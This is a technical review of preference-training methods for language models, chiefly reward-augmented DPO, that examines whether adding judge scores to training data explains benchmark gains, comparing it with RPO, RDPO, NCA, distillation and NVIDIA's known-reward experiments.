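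Open recipes have used scores in several of these ways. The Allen Institute for AI built the preference data for OLMo 2, another of its open models, in nearly the same way as Tülu 3's, so it used scores only to pick the pairs. NVIDIA also put the score gap into the loss for Nemotron-4. For mathematics, DeepSeekMath used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average.

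## Does adding scores repair the failures it targets?

Zhang and colleagues claim that a model trained on reward-augmented data should retain good responses that were rejected in their pairs, stop learning poor responses that were preferred, and produce better answers than most of those in its training data. Higher benchmark scores don't confirm these claims, because a model can improve for other reasons. Each claim also implies a narrower prediction about the trained model, and the evidence for those predictions is uneven.

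### The probability of good rejected responses

Zhang and colleagues tested the first claim. They took the rejected responses in UltraFeedback's test set that had scored above 5 and calculated their average log-probability under three models: Qwen2-7B-Instruct before preference training, the same model after ordinary DPO, and the same model after DPO on reward-augmented data. Ordinary DPO lowered the average substantially, while reward-augmented DPO lowered it only slightly.

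So ordinary DPO does make good rejected responses less likely in practice. How much the new data fixes this depends on the goal score in the prompt during the measurement, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify that score.

The earlier prompt with ten equally likely responses (one scored 9, one scored 8 and eight scored 1) shows how much the goal matters. The table gives the optimal model's shares when the KL-regularized objective uses the goal-conditioned reward, which is the negative squared difference between the score and the goal.

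| Goal in the prompt | $\beta$ | Response scored 9 | Response scored 8 | Eight responses scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 8 | 1 | 27% | 73% | about 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 95% | 5% | about 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 57% | 42% | 0.2% |

At a goal of 8, the response scored 8 becomes seven times as likely. The deployed model receives a goal of 10. At that goal, the same response loses half its probability when $\beta$ is 1 and gains a lot when $\beta$ is 10. The practical method uses only the order of these rewards, so a trained model won't match the table. But a response scored 8 is chosen only in records with a goal of 8, so its probability at that goal is a poor guide to its probability at 10.

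If the prompts contained each rejected response's own score, the measurement covers the one setting where training favors those responses. The small remaining drop in their likelihood would then be likelihood displacement, because training treats a rejected response as chosen when the goal is its own score.

If the prompts contained no goal score, the result may only mean that training changed the model less. Zhang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ and label smoothing for this model, so the ordinary DPO loss on a pair is lowest once the log-probabilities of the two responses have moved apart by about 85. For prompts without a goal score, the opposing records in reward-augmented data create no such target. If the model did change less for this reason, bad rejected responses would have kept their probability too. Zhang and colleagues plot only the responses that scored above 5, so we can't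 tell whether the model kept the good ones selectively.

The useful measurement would use a goal of 10. The untrained model would need to be measured with the same prompt, because the added instruction also changes its probabilities.

A cutoff of 5 is also low for a "good" response. If Qwen2 usually writes answers that GPT-4 would score 8, training should make a response scored 6 less likely, so keeping its probability unchanged is a mistake. Averaging the responses scored 6 with those scored 9 hides this mistake.

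### Training without the good rejected responses

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether this mechanism matters. In a reversed record, the rejected response becomes the chosen one. Zhang and colleagues removed the reversed records for high-scoring rejected responses in one dataset and for low-scoring ones in another, then trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on each. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 results.

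| Training data | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Unadjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 20.93 | 18.22 |
| Ordinary pairs | 21.46 | 19.35 |
| All reward-augmented records | 31.17 | 27.58 |
| Without high-scoring rejected responses as goals | 29.36 | 27.04 |
| Without low-scoring rejected responses as goals | 31.81 | 27.28 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from high-scoring rejected responses helps. Their results support this, but the effect is small. Reward-augmented data raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.71 points over ordinary DPO, and removing the high-scoring goals reduced that gain by 1.81 points, or 19%. On the unadjusted win rate, removing them reduced the 8.23-point gain by 0.54 points, or 7%.

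Even the 1.81 points may be noise. Viano and colleagues report standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points for AlpacaEval win rates between 15% and 23%. Comparing two models on the same questions can be somewhat more precise, but the table has only one result per dataset, so it doesn't capture variation between training runs.

The filter also removes records that may be useful for another reason. A record with a goal of 8 teaches the model what separates an 8 from a 9, which may help it interpret a request for a 10. Removing such records could therefore hurt even if keeping good rejected responses had no value. On the other hand, the filter may understate the value of keeping those responses. Responses scored 8 that won their pairs stay in the data as examples of an 8, and the model may apply what it learns from them to similar responses that lost.

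Neither problem seems large enough to change the main result. Most of the improvement remains when high-scoring rejected responses are never chosen at their own scores, so something else must explain most of it.

### Telling good answers from poor ones

The second claim is that the model learns what distinguishes different levels of quality. If so, its answers should get worse when the prompt asks for a lower score, and they do. The length-controlled win rate of Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2 model was 31.17% at a goal of 10, 28.66% at 8 and 25.56% at 6. (An untrained model might also respond to the number, which calls for a control with the score prompt alone.)

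The drop is steady but modest. At a goal of 6, the model still beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points, keeping 42% of its advantage even when asked for a mediocre answer. If the scores were well calibrated, a request for a 6 would produce answers that GPT-4 grades at about 6. A win rate against a fixed baseline can't confirm this, but it would be easy to check by grading the outputs on the original scale and comparing the grades with the goals, as Gallego did for models trained on written rubrics.

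How the model generalizes across goals might explain the strong result at 6. If its preference between two responses flips when the goal passes the midpoint of their scores, as under linear generalization, then at a goal of 6 it would still prefer a response scored 9 to one scored 1, because their midpoint is 5. It would prefer the worse response only in pairs whose scores average more than 6. Goals of 1 or 2 would reverse nearly every pair and be a much harder test, but the sweep goes no lower than 6.

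The sweep also doesn't directly test whether the model has stopped learning poor winners, meaning chosen responses with low scores. A model could pass the sweep by changing the length, detail or tone of its answers while still having learned some poor winners. A direct test would compare the probability of these responses at a goal of 10 before and after training.

In the filtering experiment, removing the records that taught the model to produce low-scoring rejected responses on request raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.64 points and lowered the unadjusted one by 0.30. Both changes are too small to interpret. The experiment therefore shows no sign that training the model to write bad answers improved its good ones, although Zhang and colleagues describe their method as learning from the full spectrum of response quality. The test is incomplete because low-scoring responses that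 were preferred in their pairs stayed in the data.

Converting the scores linearly to other ranges made little difference either.

| Score range | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Unadjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 29.85 | 26.12 |
| 1 to 10 | 31.17 | 27.58 |
| 1 to 100 | 31.81 | 27.96 |

Converting the scores linearly to a range of 1 to 100 adds no information. A 9 becomes an 89 and an 8 becomes a 78, but the number of levels the judge distinguished stays the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1 to 100 range might improve performance further, but the 0.64-point improvement is more likely to be noise or an effect of how the model processes larger numbers.

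The result also cannot show how finely the model uses the scores, since a model that had learned only "high" and "low" would be insensitive to the range too. Replacing the scores with two labels, one for good responses and one for poor ones, would test this. If performance held up, the difference between an 8 and a 9 would be contributing little to it.

### What a request for a 10 can elicit

The third claim is the most ambitious. Zhang and colleagues state on their conference poster that learning from goals of 8 and 9 helps the model generalize to a goal of 10.

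The sweep fits this idea but doesn't establish it. A goal of 10 produced better answers than a goal of 8, but AlpacaEval compares the model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline, not with the best responses in UltraFeedback. The dataset also contains some responses scored 10. Zhang and colleagues call top-scoring responses sparse but don't count them, so the paper doesn't show how much the model had to extrapolate.

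Even if a model's answers were better than its training responses, that would not prove that the scores were responsible. In the delta-learning experiments of Geng and colleagues, an 8B model trained without any scores outperformed the 3B model whose answers it had learned to prefer. Pan and colleagues, however, think it unreasonable to expect DPO to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. A fair test would remove every response scored 9 or 10, train with and without goal scores on the rest, and have the original judge compare the new answers with the removed ones.

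Without that test, the best guide is theory about a closely related method. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, study methods that condition on the return, such as Decision Transformer. For a single-turn request, the action is the whole response and the return is the judge's score. With unlimited data, imitation then learns

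$$\pi(y\mid x,g) = \pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(g\mid x,y)}{P(g\mid x)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the training responses, $P(g\mid x,y)$ is the probability that the judge gives response $y$ the score $g$, and $P(g\mid x)$ is the share of all responses to the prompt that get that score.

If the judge always gives the same response the same score, $P(g\mid x,y)$ is either 1 or 0. Conditioning on a score of 10 then reproduces the responses in the data that scored 10, in their original proportions, and doesn't create anything better. If no response to that prompt scored 10, the formula divides by zero, and the model's answer depends entirely on what it has learned from other goals and prompts.

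*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for returns with several components, using probability densities. This is relevant to Zhang and colleagues' version, which puts five scores in the prompt. Few responses will get top marks on all five, so the requested combination may be much rarer than a single score of 10.

### When top scores are rare or accidental

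Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning on a high return works under two main conditions. The return must occur often enough in the data, and rewards must be nearly deterministic. (They also require the target to be updated consistently from step to step, which is automatic for a single response.) Let $\alpha$ be the lowest probability, over prompts, that a response gets the requested score, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability that the judge departs from its usual score for a response. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the requested score exceeds what the model achieves on average by at most

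$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha + 2\right)$$

If 5% of responses get a 10 and the judge departs from its usual score 1% of the time, the bound is 0.22, or about two points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the judge departs from its usual score 5% of the time, the bound is 1.1, which is more than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the bound is zero however rare the 10s are, as long as every prompt has some and the data are unlimited.

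The rarity of top scores is dangerous because a larger share of them may be accidents. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the data contain two responses to a prompt in equal numbers. The judge always gives the solid one a 9. It gives the flawed one a 1 in 95% of cases and a 10 in the other 5%. Only the flawed response ever gets a 10, so a model that imitates responses scored 10 will always produce it, even though its average score is 1.45.

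Comparing responses doesn't help when the flawed response gets a 10, because the relabeled record at that goal marks it as chosen and the solid response as rejected. No record at that goal has the opposite order. Argilla found errors of this kind in UltraFeedback, where some responses had a score of 10 but very negative critiques.

Asking for a 9 would solve the problem in this example, because the solid response always wins at that goal. A model that generalizes smoothly from 9 to 10 might also be little affected by the few misleading 10s. The extrapolation that Zhang and colleagues hope for could therefore protect the model from these errors as well as improve it, but only if the misjudged 10s are too few to outweigh what the model has learned at lower goals.

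In another example, no choice of goal helps. The judge gives only a 10 or a 1. A good response makes up 5% of the data and gets a 10 95% of the time, while a poor response makes up the other 95% and gets a 10 5% of the time, so each response accounts for half of the 10s. A model trained by imitation therefore produces the poor response half the time when asked for a 10, even though the judge is right about each response 95% of the time.

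Reward-augmented DPO can do better in this case. When a pair compares the two responses and doesn't end in a tie, the good one is 361 times as likely as the poor one to get the 10. If the reference model produces the two responses in the same proportions as the data, the trained model would give the good response 95% of the time at $\beta = 1$. Keeping the ties would bring this back to 50%. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used, the optimal model would give the good response almost every time, with or without the ties. Comparing responses has this advantage because a pair gives both equal weight, however common each one is.

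Limited data make rare scores a problem even when the judge is consistent. The error bound for a finite dataset is proportional to $1/\alpha$ and shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples. If 10s are ten times rarer, the bound is ten times larger, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as many examples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find a similar rate for imitating only the best part of the data, so conditioning on the score has no clear theoretical advantage over that simpler method.

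Examples with low returns can inform the model about high ones, as the poster describes, if the set of policies is small and structured enough. Nobody has shown that a 7B language model generalizes this way from numbers in its prompt, though Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes something similar.

A model could also improve on its training data by combining the best parts of different responses, such as the accurate opening of one and the clear conclusion of another. In reinforcement learning this is called stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned imitation can't do it in general, even with unlimited data, because one number describes the whole sequence. Reward-augmented data has the same limitation, since the judge's score doesn't show which parts of a response were good. A pretrained language model may already be able to combine good parts, but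 the goal score would then only elicit an ability learned in pretraining.

### Likelihoods under other score-based losses

Researchers mostly report the quality of the model's output for losses that use the score gap, such as RPO, RDPO and distillation. Measurements of what these losses do to good rejected responses are hard to find.

Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performed about as well as earlier direct alignment methods on unbiased preference data, and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. This supports their claim of robustness. But fitting the score gap alone doesn't guarantee that the chosen responses keep their probability, and these results don't show whether they did.

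Viano and colleagues also report win rates, but two of their experiments give indirect evidence on whether limiting the implicit reward gap helps. In one, they varied $V$ in ML-RDPO, where a smaller $V$ gives the squared term more weight. Training lowered a Zephyr-7B model's AlpacaEval win rate from 15.1% to 2.4% at $V = 1$, but raised it to 17.7% at $V = 1/10$ and 23.5% at $V = 1/100$. One explanation is that a stronger squared term stopped the gap from growing too far. But changing $V$ also changes the size of the updates, and the win rate alone doesn't show which effect mattered.

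The other experiment added a penalty to RDPO that discourages the implicit reward gap from leaving a fixed range around the scaled score gap. This improved the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. RDPO alone sets no upper limit on this gap, so the improvement suggests that the limit itself helps.

The likelihood results for NCA and those from Li and colleagues, which concern losses that fit each response separately, are about preferred responses. They don't show what happens to the likelihood of a response scored 8 that lost to one scored 9.

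Existing data would be enough to settle whether adding scores repairs these failures. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, a researcher could calculate the log-probability of every scored response before and after training with DPO, reward-augmented DPO, RPO, RDPO and distillation, then group the results by score and by whether the response won or lost its pair. For reward-augmented DPO, the researcher would run the calculation with a goal score of 10 in the prompt, then separately with the response's own score and with no score. Training each model to about the same KL divergence from the reference model would keep a method from looking good just because it had changed the model less.

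The researcher would also need to know which responses should gain probability. They could estimate the threshold for each prompt by sampling answers from the reference model and scoring them with the same judge, much as QRPO does. A method that repairs the failures should raise the probability of responses that score above the threshold, even those that lost their comparison, and lower the probability of responses that score below it, even those that won.

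Finally, *Rethinking DPO* reports that the probability lost by scored responses can shift to responses outside the training distribution. Grading new samples from each trained model with a judge not used in training would show whether those responses are good.

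## Do the benchmark gains come from the scores?

The main evidence for reward-augmented data is benchmark results. Zhang and colleagues trained five models on it, and all five did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the same models after ordinary DPO. Four started as instruction-tuned models. The fifth, SPPO, is Gemma-2-9B-It after further preference training on UltraFeedback with self-play preference optimization.

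Each cell in the table gives three results, for the starting model, ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, and DPO on the reward-augmented version. Length is the average number of characters in an AlpacaEval answer. The academic average covers six tests of mathematics, reasoning, science and truthfulness.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Academic average (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
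| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19.65 / 18.76 / 25.99 | 17.0 / 17.6 / 18.3 | 49.21 / 50.34 / 50.05 | 1503 / 1643 / 2270 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.93 / 21.46 / 31.17 | 24.3 / 21.9 / 30.1 | 53.65 / 53.74 / 54.54 | 1788 / 1797 / 1789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.79 / 28.67 / 31.20 | 26.9 / 33.0 / 34.4 | 51.78 / 53.50 / 54.37 | 2081 / 2053 / 2006 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.20 / 50.70 / 59.27 | 42.8 / 35.8 / 43.9 | 58.02 / 59.22 / 59.75 | 1572 / 1464 / 1872 |
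| SPPO | 55.60 / 52.75 / 60.97 | 47.6 / 40.4 / 49.0 | 57.77 / 58.77 / 59.55 | 1822 / 1544 / 2543 |

The lead over ordinary DPO in length-controlled win rate ranges from 2.5 points for Llama to 9.7 for Qwen2 and averages 7.3. Each cell has only one result, but errors of a point or two can't explain a lead that appears on every model.

On Arena-Hard, some of the lead comes from ordinary DPO making models worse. It lowered Gemma's score by 7.0 points and SPPO's by 7.2, while DPO on the reward-augmented data raised them by only 1.1 and 1.4 points. The reversed records may explain the difference, since they cancel much of the general push toward UltraFeedback's chosen responses, many of which came from models weaker than Gemma. With Llama, ordinary DPO produced most of the improvement, and augmentation added 1.4 points.

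The gap is much smaller on the academic benchmarks. Training on reward-augmented data beat ordinary DPO by 0.5 to 0.9 points on four models, while ordinary DPO did slightly better on Mistral. For Llama, the gain comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Llama scored 63.3% on it with reward-augmented data and 56.6% with ordinary DPO, but averaged 0.3 points lower with reward-augmented data on the other five tests.

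### More data, a special prompt or longer answers

Augmentation doubles the number of training records, so the gain might come from longer training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues augmented only the first half of UltraFeedback and discarded the rest. The resulting dataset had as many records as the original but half as many prompts.

Trained on this dataset, Qwen2 reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.56% and kept 83% of the lead over ordinary DPO that it had with the full augmented dataset. Gemma reached 53.12%, compared with 50.70% with ordinary DPO and 59.27% with the full augmented dataset, so it kept only 28% of its lead. On Arena-Hard, both models kept between 60% and 70% of their leads.

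The half-size dataset used half the prompts and still beat ordinary DPO, so the number of records can't fully explain the gains. But most of Gemma's AlpacaEval gain depended on the full dataset, which has more prompts and takes twice as many training steps. Running ordinary DPO for two passes over the original data would match the full augmented run in both prompts and training steps.

The prompt may also explain part of the gains, because the augmented models are asked for a response that scores 10 during the benchmark and the baselines aren't. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same request to the Qwen2 model trained with ordinary DPO, its length-controlled win rate rose from 21.46% to 24.44%, even though it had never seen the instruction in training. That increase is 31% of the augmented model's original 9.7-point lead, which falls to 6.7 points when both models receive the same prompt.

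This control also changes the comparison at lower goal scores. When prompted for a 6, the augmented model had a length-controlled win rate of 25.56%, about a percentage point above the ordinary DPO model prompted for a 10. Without the length adjustment, its win rate was lower than the ordinary model's, at 18.88% against 20.75%. Zhang and colleagues report the prompt control only for Qwen2, so the prompt could explain a different share of the gain for the other four models.

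Longer answers can't explain the gains for every model, since Qwen2 and Llama both improved while Qwen2's answers stayed the same length and Llama's got slightly shorter. For the other three models, answers were longer after augmented training than after ordinary DPO, by 28% for Gemma, 38% for Mistral and 65% for SPPO. SPPO's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 66.4% after augmented training and 40.6% after ordinary DPO, but adjusting for length shrinks that 26-point lead to 8 points. Arena-Hard's standard score isn't adjusted for length. On that benchmark, Mistral's answers grew by 75% and its score rose by 0.7 points.

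### Scores from the model's own implicit reward

One of Zhang and colleagues' own results is the hardest to reconcile with the case for scores. They trained Qwen2 with ordinary DPO and calculated the implicit reward of every response in UltraFeedback by comparing the trained model's probabilities with the original model's. They then relabeled the pairs using these rewards instead of GPT-4's scores and trained the original Qwen2 again.

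| Training data for Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Unadjusted win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 21.46 | 19.35 | 8.33 | 21.9 |
| Augmented with GPT-4's scores | 31.17 | 27.58 | 8.47 | 30.1 |
| Augmented with implicit rewards | 32.61 | 29.15 | 8.49 | 28.3 |

Augmenting the data with implicit rewards works about as well as augmenting it with GPT-4's scores. But the implicit rewards come from a DPO model trained only on rankings, so they contain nothing from GPT-4 beyond which response won each pair. If the method worked by restoring information that the pairs had lost, the implicit rewards should have done worse.

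Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that DPO doesn't fully exploit the data it has. That seems right, and it makes the method useful for datasets without scores. On this evidence, a developer can get the gain from rankings alone, though this requires a second training run.

A defender of scores could reply that implicit rewards are also graded scores, and perhaps better ones than GPT-4's. A model trained on tens of thousands of pairs may average out GPT-4's mistakes, such as the scores of 10 it gave to responses with negative critiques. Graded quality would then still matter, but a model could learn it from rankings alone.

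It is also possible that the scores matter very little beyond their order. In a fully augmented dataset, each response is chosen once and rejected once, so the model needs the scores to learn which response is better. A simple test would be to give every winner a 10 and every loser a 1. If the gains remained, they would come from the reversed records and the prompt, and the difference between a 9-against-8 pair and a 9-against-1 pair would have contributed nothing.

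### SPPO and the five-attribute prompt

Zhang and colleagues cite the SPPO result as further evidence that augmentation gets more out of the same data. SPPO had already trained on UltraFeedback, and another round of ordinary DPO made it worse, while a round on the augmented data raised its length-controlled win rate by 5.4 points from 55.60%. But one round of training on the augmented data took Gemma itself to 59.27%. Starting from SPPO instead added 1.7 points and made answers 36% longer.

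The five-attribute version is better evidence that the content of the scores matters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the responses itself, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them for complexity, instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and intellectual depth. With all five scores in the prompt, the trained model had a length-controlled win rate of 56.57%, compared with 48.73% for a version with only ArmoRM's overall score.

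Five scores can distinguish responses that have the same total, such as an honest but thin one and a thorough but overconfident one. But they also add the words "helpfulness" and "honesty" to the model's input, and those words could act as instructions. Prompting the ordinary DPO model for top scores on the same five attributes would show how much the words contribute.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as the best in its model family, ahead of SimPO at 53.70% and OpenChat at 17.48%. OpenChat is a weak comparison, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 22.92% before this training. Fan and colleagues compiled results for the same starting model and reward model that put SimPO at 55.6% and ordinary DPO at 51.9%, which would cut the lead over SimPO to one point.

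### Results against other score-based methods

In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues started from Zephyr-SFT, a 7B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and used UltraFeedback's existing responses. They report no length-controlled figure for SteerLM.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Unadjusted win rate (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-SFT | 6.21 | 3.94 | 893 |
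| SteerLM | – | 8.21 | 1585 |
| Directional Preference Alignment | 11.13 | 10.58 | 1671 |
| NCA, pairs | 11.50 | 8.43 | 1287 |
| DPO | 11.60 | 8.58 | 1240 |
| NCA, scored responses | 12.87 | 9.56 | 1364 |
| InfoNCA, pairs | 13.68 | 11.00 | 1449 |
| InfoNCA, scored responses | 14.83 | 11.34 | 1338 |
| Reward-augmented DPO | 16.66 | 13.37 | 1812 |

Reward-augmented DPO ranked first, but InfoNCA beat DPO by 2.1 points even when trained only on pairs. Moving from pairs to scored responses added 1.2 points for InfoNCA and 1.4 for NCA. These small gains are the closest measure in the table of what scores add within one method. Directional Preference Alignment and SteerLM, which learn by imitation alone, did not clearly beat DPO.

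The results for reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), NVIDIA's loss for fitting score gaps, are harder to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, RPO lowered Qwen2's length-controlled win rate slightly, from 20.93% to 20.29%, and Gemma's from 49.20% to 43.14%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the model's own responses and a small ranking model as the judge, RPO reached 40.8%, ordinary DPO 41.8% and reward-augmented DPO 48.2%. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for eight other baselines in that comparison, including SimPO at 44.7%, from Meng and colleagues' paper.

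Viano and colleagues found RPO much more competitive. They trained three models on UltraFeedback pairs and tested each on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RPO did best in one of the six tests, with Llama on AlpacaEval. Their own loss, Rating DPO (RDPO), did best in all three Arena-Hard tests, and its maximum-likelihood version (ML-RDPO) did best in the other two AlpacaEval tests. Methods that used only rankings or only ratings did worse in every test. In a separate experiment on Mistral, ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had scores.

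Differences in tuning probably explain part of the disagreement. Viano and colleagues tuned RDPO's weight $\beta_1$ and ML-RDPO's variance $V$, but for most other methods they kept DPO's default $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. RDPO's win rate on Zephyr ranged from 11.7% to 23.4% depending on $\beta_1$, and the untrained model's was 15.1%. Without tuning, RDPO could have looked as bad as RPO did in the other paper. Viano and colleagues also chose $\beta_1$ and $V$ using AlpacaEval, one of the two benchmarks they report.

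Zhang and colleagues don't give the settings for their RPO runs, although the results should depend heavily on them. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value they used for DPO, a score gap of 1 requires log-probabilities to move 100 apart if $\eta = 1$ but only 1 apart if $\eta = 0.01$.

The two groups may not have tested the same loss. Viano and colleagues write RPO's KL divergence with the model's probability first, while NVIDIA puts the target first. If Viano and colleagues' code follows their formula, the initial push is a quarter of the score gap, which is 0.25 for scores of 9 and 8, and 2 for scores of 9 and 1. NVIDIA's version gives 0.23 and 0.50. The reversed loss would therefore concentrate on the widest gaps, much as distillation does. Viano and colleagues call RPO difficult to tune and blame a lack of smoothness in its loss, but both versions of the formula are smooth.

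On much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, they retuned the baselines too. RPO and Rating IPO did best at 135 million parameters, RPO, Rating IPO and RDPO were about equal at 360 million, and RDPO was clearly ahead at 1.7 billion. The best $\beta_1$ was 0.005 for the 1.7B model and 0.1 for the 7B model, so a value that works well for one model can work poorly for another.

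The starting models also differed. Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It were finished chat models, and ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback barely improved them. Viano and colleagues' three main models had been through only supervised fine-tuning, which leaves more room for improvement.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows how much supervised fine-tuning before DPO can affect the results. It compares models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with the original instruction-tuned model. Excluding ties, Qwen won 46.9% of comparisons when DPO was applied directly to the instruction-tuned model, 79.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 82.0% after fine-tuning followed by DPO. DPO therefore added only about three points to fine-tuning. For Gemma, the corresponding results were 47.1%, 50.1% and 54.2%.

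Finally, the studies used different judges. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4-class judges, which probably share some of the preferences behind UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores. Viano and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by another company, so their gains are less likely to come from shared preferences. However, they don't report a length adjustment.

### NVIDIA's experiment with a known reward

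A cleaner test would give every method perfect scores and then judge the results by the same standard. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA did this by defining quality as the score from a strong reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM. Its scores contain no errors in this setting because the goal of training is to raise them.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers. Each model then generated several responses to each of another 120,000 real user prompts, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random other response became the rejected one. After training, the reward model compared each model's answers with those of its fine-tuned starting point on 1,024 new prompts from the same source.

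| Objective | Responses per prompt | Source of responses | Win rate, 8B (%) | Win rate, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | Fixed file | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | Fixed file | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO | 2 | Fixed file | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO | 2 | Fixed file | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO | 4 | Fixed file | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Squared distance | 2 | Fixed file | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Squared distance | 4 | Fixed file | 60.1 | 76.1 |
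| RPO | 4 | Fresh samples | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared distance (RLOO) | 4 | Fresh samples | 77.9 | 78.5 |

KTO, a 2024 method, labels single responses as good or bad. When there are two responses, the squared distance is the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues. The 8B results are averages over three runs, with 95% confidence intervals ranging from ±0.1 to ±3.0 points. Each 70B result comes from one run.

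DPO and SimPO ignore the size of score gaps, yet they did as well as RPO. On the AlpacaEval prompts, RPO was ahead of DPO by 1.2 points at 8B and behind by 1.3 at 70B. Fitting the gaps with a squared distance was clearly worse than ignoring them. So perfect scores were useful for choosing the pairs, which every method here relied on, but including the gaps in the loss gave no measurable benefit.

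This is the strongest evidence against fitting score gaps, and it comes from the company that invented RPO. However, Sun and colleagues searched values of $\eta$ from 1 to 100 and don't report which worked best. At the top of that range, RPO behaves almost exactly like DPO, so a tie between them would be unsurprising. Even if the best value was that high, the search would have found no smaller value at which the score gaps gave a clear advantage. The experiment doesn't test putting scores in the prompt or using losses that fit each response separately.

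Adding a third and fourth response per prompt to a fixed dataset made no consistent difference. This conflicts with the InfoNCA results of Chen and colleagues, where the improvement seemed to come from the extra responses. Their responses came from many models and GPT-4 graded the outcome, whereas here all four responses came from the model being trained. Similar responses probably teach a model less than varied ones.

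Fresh responses helped RPO more than switching to any other loss would have. Sampling during training raised its win rate by more than eight points at both sizes. With the squared distance, sampling added 17.8 points at 8B but only 2.4 at 70B. Repeating offline training, with new responses from the latest model and partly new prompts each time, also helped. Over three rounds of offline RPO, the 70B model's win rate went from 75.9% to 85.2% to 90.3%, about the same as after three rounds of online training (90.1%). The 8B model improved just as steadily with plain DPO, from 68.0% to 83.0%.

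The advantage of online training depended on access to the true reward. When Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the pairs and used it in place of the true reward, online RPO won only 57.3% of comparisons at 8B and 52.9% at 70B. The learned reward kept rising during training while the true reward fell.

They also checked whether MT-Bench could have ranked these methods. They trained the 8B model three times on each of two sets of prompts. Reward and win rate rose steadily during training, and the prompts from real users produced better results on test prompts of the same kind. MT-Bench scores, graded by Mistral Large 2, fluctuated too much to show a difference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reward-augmented data scored 0 to 0.32 points out of 10 higher than ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, and less than 0.15 higher on four of the five models, so those differences are poor evidence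 either way.

### Large comparisons with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), who are outside these groups, compared eight direct alignment losses on pairs without scores in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They used the same search over settings for each loss, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. Four of the losses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, compare the two responses in a pair. The other four, including the pair version of NCA, push the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately.

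After tuning, the differences within each group were mostly small. On Arena-Hard, a Llama 3.1 8B model scored 19.0–21.5% with the four pairwise losses and 13.5–17.3% with the other four. If the eight losses were split into two groups of four at random, the chance that the pairwise group would have the four highest scores is 1 in 70. The pairwise losses also all scored higher than the others with Mistral 7B. Results for a 3B model were mixed, and on a simple summarization task seven of the eight losses had win rates of 90–93%.

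Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation is that a property that looked like a defect earlier is useful. A pairwise loss doesn't change when the implicit rewards of both responses shift together, whereas a loss that controls each response separately keeps adjusting the general level of the rewards even on pairs the model already ranks correctly. They argue that this leaves a model of limited capacity with less capacity for harder pairs. They consider it an open question whether removing the bias in that general level is beneficial.

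This result also weakens the case that NCA suits reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues had found NCA far ahead of DPO on mathematics, but in the tuned comparison, pairwise losses matched or beat the other losses on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The comparison did not test fitting individual scores, because none of the eight losses was given scores. QRPO, which derives its targets from scores, at least matched the pairwise losses in the QRPO paper's own large search.

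The effect of tuning alone is the most useful figure for judging claimed gains. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added an adjustable $\beta$ to two losses that lacked one, length-controlled win rates rose by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Moving ORPO's supervised term into a separate stage before preference training raised its rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, just above DPO's 23.4%. These changes are as large as the gains papers attribute to scores, and they involve no new information about the responses.

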